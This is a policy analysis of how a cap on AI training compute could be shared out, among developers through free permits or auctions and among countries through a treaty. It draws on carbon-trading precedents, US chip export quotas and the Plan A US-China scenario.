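Shares also change quickly. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In 2025 Anthropic's bill for cloud computing was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the two companies shared 100 permits in proportion to that spending, Anthropic would get about 29. If the regulator instead used Epoch AI's estimates of their capacity at the end of 2025, Anthropic would get 41. At $1 billion a permit, the choice between these two reasonable measures of 2025 compute would be worth $12 billion a year.

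The regulator would need the companies' own records, because outside estimates are too rough. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Across that interval, with the other four developers at their central estimates, DeepMind's share of the five would range from 18% to 36%. Even with exact chip counts, companies could dispute how different chips are compared. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their maximum speed at one kind of arithmetic, but chips with the same speed can differ in memory and software. Companies would probably lobby over the conversion rates, as European firms lobbied over benchmarks.

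Whether quotas went to the owners of compute or to its users would matter more than any of this. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use. If quotas followed ownership, OpenAI, probably the largest user among the AI developers, would get almost no permits, and the companies it rents from would get them instead. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis would earn permits for SpaceX if quotas followed ownership, and for Anthropic, which Epoch AI lists as its user, if they followed use.

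### How few buyers the market would have

OpenAI had about 28% of the five developers' combined compute at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and SpaceX's AI division 10%. In a market of five, each company would be large enough to move the permit price, which would create the costs that Hahn's theory of market power predicts.

RGGI lets each buyer take at most a quarter of the permits at auction. If compute quotas were auctioned under the same limit, OpenAI and DeepMind could not buy their present shares, and neither could Alder or Birch in the invented case.

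A wider cap would make the market more competitive by bringing in more buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. To cover all of it, the government would have to regulate many companies whose work has little to do with the risks of advanced AI. Capping chip purchases instead would not make the market much more competitive, because Nvidia's four or five largest customers make up about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

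### A reserve for new developers

If Dogwood grew as fast as Anthropic's spending, it would go from 5 units to 20 in one year and want 80 the year after. A reserve of 10 units would be too small for one successful newcomer, let alone several. But it could help companies get started. At the speed assumed for the ten thousand chips in the earlier example, one unit carries out about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A newcomer with one unit could carry out that many operations in roughly five months.

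A free unit would also be worth $1 billion to anyone allowed to sell it, so people would start companies to collect permits, and Alder would set up subsidiaries to do the same. The government could treat related companies as one and forbid resale. If it also took back unused permits, newcomers would run chips just to keep their permits.

Instead of giving newcomers free permits, the government might do better to sell them permits from the reserve at the auction price and let them pay later. As Åhman and colleagues argued for power plants, a newcomer's real disadvantage is a lack of cash. Dogwood would then get time to pay for its five permits instead of receiving a $5 billion gift.

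European governments wanted newcomers because they wanted competition. A government that caps compute because it fears a race between AI developers may not want another developer close behind the leaders. If so, it could reserve permits for purposes such as medical research or safety testing rather than for new companies.

### Would customers pay for the permits?

European power companies raised their prices because every megawatt-hour used up permits. If the AI cap covers only training and research, the four AI companies need no permits to answer questions with models they have already trained, so the permit price does not raise the cost of an extra answer. Alder might even move chips from training to serving customers, which would push prices down. It could charge more if the cap stopped rivals from developing better models, but that would be because it faced weaker competition, not because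 it was passing on the permit price. If the cap also covered the chips that answer questions, the comparison with electricity would be much closer.

No market for compute permits exists, so the evidence on windfalls has to come from chips. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price (Eastmoney, *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租*, 2026). Rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch. Anyone who had bought such chips at the old price made a windfall, much as a power company did when it received free permits.

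Yet AI itself became cheaper. Kress said the price of a token, the small unit of text by which companies charge for AI, had fallen nearly 60% since May. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that average prices fell 39% in one month while rents for three common chips rose 4% to 11%. Such an average can fall partly because customers switch to cheaper models, since it gives more weight to models that people use more.

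Falling prices can hide the permit costs that companies pass on to customers. Suppose a job takes one hour on an H100, which costs $2.35 for the hour, or $3.49 with the permit. If better software halves the time, the job costs $1.75 with the permit and would cost $1.18 without it. Customers see the price halve, but they are still paying 57 cents for a permit that the company may have received free.

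AI companies also ration compute. According to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026), in the spring of 2026 OpenAI dropped its video model Sora, partly to free compute, and set daily limits for some subscribers, while Anthropic metered use during busy hours. Prices do not reflect the effect of this scarcity on customers who wait or go without.

The windfall would last only while compute was scarce. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply within recent weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the rising rents in the other two reports. If the four companies came to want fewer than 100 units, their permits would be worth nothing, as Europe's were by the end of 2007.

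### Would a leader sell to a rival?

AI companies sell compute to their competitors. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. Google rents chips to both Anthropic and OpenAI, although its own AI lab competes with them.

These deals are weaker evidence than they look. SpaceX had the least compute of the five developers, so it had less of a lead to protect. Also, a company that rents out chips can order more, but under a cap Alder could replace a permit it had sold only by buying one from another rival.

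Suppose Alder could earn $900 million from its last unit and Dogwood offers $1 billion for it. Alder would sell if it compared only those two figures. But if Dogwood would use the unit to win customers who bring Alder $300 million in profit, Alder would refuse any offer below $1.2 billion. Alder's minimum price rises the more both companies believe that the first to build a much better system will take most of the market. Hiding the buyer's name would not help much, since Alder has only three other companies to suspect.

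Dogwood is best protected if it can buy permits from another seller. With shrinking quotas, the government would auction 18 permits in the second year, and Dogwood could buy all 11.4 of the extra permits it would need to reach 20 units. Alder might bid for permits just to keep them from Dogwood, so the auction would also need a limit on how many each company could hold.

### Would the richest bidder win an auction?

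An auction gives permits to whoever will pay most. If lenders and investors back every profitable project, the highest bidder will be the company that expects to earn most from the compute, however much cash it has. Anthropic's history gives some support to this assumption, since its compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A case study listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the growth of frontier compute.

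Dogwood might find it harder. To use 20 units, it would pay about $41 billion a year to rent chips and another $20 billion for permits, though quarterly auctions would spread the cost over the year. Free quotas would not make competition fairer, because Alder would receive $45 billion a year more than Dogwood and could use the money to outbid it for any permits on sale.

An auction would mainly hurt people whose work earns no revenue. A university that finds a flaw in every company's models may do the public a great deal of good, but that work brings in no money to bid with. The government could help it cheaply, since one per cent of the $100 billion would buy a whole unit.

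### Chips that companies bought before the cap

Companies that bought chips before the cap would probably ask for free permits as compensation. If Alder owned chips for 60 units when the cap limited it to 50, the equipment for the other 10 would have cost $50 billion, at $5 billion a unit. That rate is based on Epoch AI's estimate that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and holds the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s.

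But Alder would not lose the whole $50 billion. If the cap covered only training and research, Alder could use the spare chips to serve customers or rent them out. It would lose more if the cap covered every use, but even then, delaying the use of chips costs much less than losing them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, a little over 5% of its total value.

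Permanent free quotas would compensate firms for far more than any such loss. Alder would receive permits worth $50 billion every year, long after its old chips had worn out. Cloud companies often spread the cost of a chip over six years, which is about as long as the shrinking quotas would last.

Warning companies that a cap might come would weaken many of their claims based on past use. When capacity grows 2.6 times in a year, companies will have bought more than 60% of the chips in use a year after the warning with the knowledge that a cap was possible. The argument from legitimate expectations gives them little basis for complaint about those chips.

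It is also unclear whom the government should compensate. AI developers often sign leases of four or five years, and some last much longer. At a planned site in Ohio, OpenAI is to rent about 4.25 gigawatts for 20 years, and Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of the project's credit. If the free permits went to the site's owner, OpenAI could owe rent on chips it was not allowed to use. Nvidia might have to cover the rent if OpenAI failed to pay it.

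### Where a unit of compute differs from a tonne of carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, so a trade between two factories does no extra harm. But if the main danger from compute comes from the most capable systems, 100 units in one training run may be far riskier than one unit in each of 100 runs. When Dogwood sells five permits to Alder, total compute stays the same, but the largest possible run grows. A compute market would therefore need a limit on the size of each run, or a rule like Christoph's that riskier runs use up more permits.

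Large training runs also make the market work less smoothly. A factory that is one permit short can cut one more tonne of emissions, but a company that needs 30 units for a training run may get little from 29, so whoever owns the thirtieth can demand a very high price. The problem is smaller if a company can wait, since Cedar could do the same run on 15 units in twice the time. The government could also help by accepting bids for whole packages of permits.

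The number of developers that can compete at the frontier depends on how much of all training compute the largest run uses. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, point out that at most two developers can work at that scale if the largest run uses half of the total, and at most 20 if it uses a twentieth. They found that about 90% of training compute in 2023 went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. A compute cap divided according to past use could therefore determine how many companies stay at the frontier, which no carbon cap did for cement or electricity.

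Better algorithms weaken a compute cap because they let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. If the compute needed halved every year, after three years 100 units would do the work that 800 do now, and a government that wanted to hold capability steady would have to cut the cap from 100 units to 12.5. Alder's free quota would fall from 50 to 6.25, and the companies would oppose every reduction. Cleaner furnaces lower the price of emissions permits by reducing the number companies need, but better algorithms may raise the price of compute permits, because each unit of compute becomes more useful.

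Lifland warns of a "software overhang" if a government delays only training runs. Researchers would keep improving their algorithms during the delay, and AI could advance suddenly once the government allowed the next large run. Others might also steal the unused improvements. Lifland therefore prefers limiting all the compute that companies use for AI research.

Allocating permits by past use may also reward the companies that took the most risk. Suppose Birch had halved its use in the baseline year to test its models more carefully, while the others carried on. Its free quota would be 17.6 units instead of 30, a loss of $12.4 billion a year, and Alder's would rise to 58.8. Carbon markets similarly gave fewer free permits to factories that had cut emissions early. The objection is more serious with AI, because Birch would lose permits for the caution that the cap is meant to bring about.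 High use does not prove recklessness, since Alder may have spent much of its compute on safety research. A regulator with audited records could give full credit for such work, and could let a company that had paused for safety reasons use an earlier year as its baseline.

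## How could capped compute be divided among states?

A government may refuse to cap its own companies' compute if rival countries don't cap theirs. An international cap would solve that problem, but it would have to be divided among countries that start from very unequal positions. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States, about 10% to China, and the remaining 18% to all other countries combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

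Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site's history). That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will reach only about 15% by 2031, and puts Europe's at about 5%.

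If the cap covered only the training of the most advanced models, the shares would be even more unequal. A chart by Dror Poleg shows the United States and China with nearly all of the estimated training compute for such models.

### How well can anyone measure a country's share?

Quotas based on existing chips would need better figures than these. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gave China 15% in May 2025, compared with the 10% estimated from customs records. The first figure counts large clusters and the second counts chips delivered since 2022, so a treaty would have to choose between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the difference of five percentage points equals about 855,000 of them, or more than ten sites like Horinger.

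The cluster data are also incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that they cover 10% to 20% of the world's capacity but describes the split between countries as broadly representative. Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Smuggling makes any count of existing chips both uncertain and awkward. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its central figure of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. The owners of these chips now have reason to hide them. If existing chips earned permits, China would have a reason to declare the smuggled ones, but the United States would have to reward purchases that broke its export rules.

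### The American chip quotas of 2025

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Framework, the closest thing so far to national compute quotas. It limited exports of advanced AI chips, of which the US is the main supplier. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, could buy the chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could in effect buy none. Most other countries each got a quota equal to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027.

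A government could double its country's quota by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the quota. A company that met American security standards could also apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years, so a country could receive more chips than its quota allowed.

The basic quota took no account of past use, output or population. India and Luxembourg had the same quota, which came to one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 14 in Luxembourg. Ten EU members were on the list of allies and the other 17 had quotas, although all 27 share a single market.

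The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. It argued that the rules would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The framework is weak evidence about how states would agree on shares, because the countries with quotas had no vote and could not sell unused quota, and the United States set no limit for itself. It does show that an exporter can count chips by destination, which a treaty would also require.

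### National caps in Plan A

In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 under which they would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% of today's world total would be about 260,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many as Horinger has.

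Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan's national caps on robots and compute as doubling every year, but the scenario itself allows them to grow fourfold a year. Both figures may be right for different periods. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, total compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Counting from 2030, that is roughly 4.6 times a year until 2033 and 1.9 times a year from then until 2040.

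In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents of compute. That is nearly 300 times as much compute as the whole world has now, and would be about 14 H100-equivalents for each American. If China received the same amount of compute per person, its cap would be about 20 billion H100-equivalents.

A July 2026 review of the scenario predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because no formula stands out as a natural compromise between the two countries. The United States would object to caps based on how many robots each country already has, and equal caps per person would reduce China's lead in robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 2 million industrial robots in China in 2024, roughly five times as many as in the United States, while China has about four times as many people.

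With chips the positions are reversed, because past use favours the United States and population favours China. Each country would therefore want a different principle for each product. Negotiators might find it easier to settle both caps together, with each side accepting past use for the product where it is behind in return for keeping its lead in the other. The review instead suggests leaving the robot cap for a year or two so that it does not delay the main agreement.

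### Existing chips, output or population?

The table compares four possible bases. The compute shares come from Epoch AI, the output shares from International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025, and the population shares from United Nations figures for the same year. Output at local prices takes into account that a dollar buys more in India than in America.

| | AI compute since 2022 | Output at market exchange rates | Output at local prices | Population |
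|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 26% | 15% | 4% |
| China | 10% | 17% | 20% | 17% |
| EU | part of the other 18% | 18% | 14% | 5% |
| India | part of the other 18% | 4% | 8% | 18% |

China would get between 17% and 20% on any basis except existing chips, so it has little reason to argue over which of the others to use. The American share ranges from 4% to 72%. India would get a far larger share if compute were divided by population rather than by output.

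Suppose the cap is 20 million H100-equivalents, all of them already in use, and the United States runs 14.4 million of them. Dividing permits by economic output at market exchange rates would give it 5.2 million, and dividing them by population would give it about 800,000. Under either rule, American companies would have to switch off most of their chips or buy permits abroad, and it is hard to imagine the Senate ratifying a treaty that required this.

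A rising cap makes compromise easier. Countries could keep permits for every chip they already have and divide only the new permits in proportion to output. Carbon negotiators could not do this because their caps had to fall. If the compute cap rose fourfold to 80 million in the first year, the United States would get 15.6 million of the 60 million new permits and hold 30 million in all. Its share would fall from 72% to 37.5%, but it would not lose any chips. China would go from 2 million to 12.2 million, or about 15%. After another year of fourfold growth, the shares would be 29% and 17%, close to what they would be if all permits were divided by output.

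The United States would still give up a lead it could otherwise keep. A common growth limit would preserve that lead, so it is a form of grandfathering, even though it sounds equal. If every country may quadruple its compute each year, a country that starts with seven times as much as its rival always has seven times as much.

China would also need chips to use its permits. Huawei could not supply another 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, so the United States and its allies would have to sell them. The United States could then limit China's share by withholding chips, even after the treaty had set that share, so China would probably insist on a right to buy chips as well as run them.

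### Would rivals trade their quotas?

Trade could make it affordable to give poorer countries a generous share of permits. If the 20 million permits were divided by population, American companies would need to buy another 13.6 million to keep their present chips running. At $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, the price assumed for the four invented companies, that would cost $136 billion a year. India could earn up to $36 billion a year from its permits, almost 1% of its output. These payments would resemble the ones high emitters would make to poor countries if carbon permits were divided equally per person, and they would probably meet the same political objections.

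The United States and China are much less likely to sell permits to each other. American export policy shows that a government will give up revenue if it is worried enough about a rival's compute. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting 3 million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029, and that looser controls could significantly erode the American advantage. A government that accepts this argument about chips would also refuse to sell permits. But policy may change. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

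Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, both countries would observe a common ceiling on how capable their AI systems may be, and raise it together. This would make trade in permits less dangerous, because extra permits would let a country run more copies of an AI system but not build a better one.

That protection lasts only as long as the agreement. If the agreement collapsed, each country would race with whatever compute it had. Forethought cites an estimate by Plan A's designers that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same relationship holds for a single country, one with seven times its rival's compute would advance about four times as fast. Governments would therefore care about their shares even under a common cap.

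A treaty could forbid direct sales between the two rivals but let both buy from other countries, up to a limit on the total each may hold. Without the limit, the richer rival could buy India's permits and upset the balance the formula was meant to create. Permits that expire every year would also help, since a seller could stop selling if relations worsened. However, the buyer would keep any chips it had built and could run them illegally after the permits expired.

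### Who should divide a national quota among firms?

States would probably insist on dividing their own quotas. The United States might auction its permits while China assigned them to chosen companies, and a treaty requiring one method would be harder to agree on. If the treaty fixes each state's total, national control need not loosen the cap as it did in the early EU carbon market, because a government can give one company more permits only by giving other domestic companies fewer. Favouring a company this way may still distort competition with foreign firms.

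The treaty would, however, need a common rule on whose quota a chip uses. Suppose Microsoft builds a data centre in India. If quotas follow location, its chips use Indian permits, and India can attract investment by offering permits along with land and electricity. If quotas follow ownership, the chips use American permits. Inspectors can check a data centre's location more easily than its ownership. But a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia, and a rule based on location would count them against Malaysia's quota while China got the benefit. A treaty meant to balance two rivals would therefore have to record who uses large amounts of compute, wherever it is.

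Small countries might do better to pool their quotas. If twenty countries pooled the 50,000 chips that the American framework allowed each of them, they would have 1 million, slightly fewer than Colossus 2 alone. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that Europe and other middle powers could build competitive frontier models with shared computing infrastructure, though keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. A treaty that banned pooling would make many small quotas useless except for sale.

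### What would bring in states with little compute?

Most countries have less power to hold up a compute treaty than Russia had over Kyoto. The United States, China and their partners make nearly all AI chips and could refuse to supply a country that stayed out, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. Astral Codex Ten says other countries' participation is not strictly necessary. Plan A would offer them data centres on their territory, access to AI systems and a share of future AI wealth, but little voting power. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that other democracies would get real influence, arguing that China would not risk being outvoted.

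Some countries have few chips but a lot of leverage. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Dutch machines print the circuits on them. A quota based on past use would give Taiwan and the Netherlands very little, although the cap could hardly work without them. Both countries would probably ask for permits or guaranteed orders in return for their cooperation.

Other countries can use an offer from one of the two powers to bargain with the other. By June 2026 the American-led Pax Silica group, which aims to secure technology supplies for AI, included the EU, India, Argentina and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that China's proposed organization has 29 founding members, among them Russia,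 Brazil and ten African countries. A country with offers from both sides has little reason to accept a cap that leaves it with almost nothing. Reserving 5% of a 20-million cap for such countries would give them permits worth $10 billion a year at the assumed price, which they could use or sell.

### The resistance of September 2026

The US and China, the two governments that matter most, are not asking for such a treaty. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. One weekend in September, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said America must stay ahead of China, and President Xi used the BRICS summit in New Delhi to promote a China-led open-source AI network for developing economies. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*,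 adds that the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's designers put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

The United States could also start by limiting only its own compute. In its August 2026 post, AI Futures Project argues that domestic limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal. The United States could then tighten its limits if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China sped up, without the two countries first agreeing on a formula. But matched limits start from what each country already has, so China would be accepting the American lead as its baseline.
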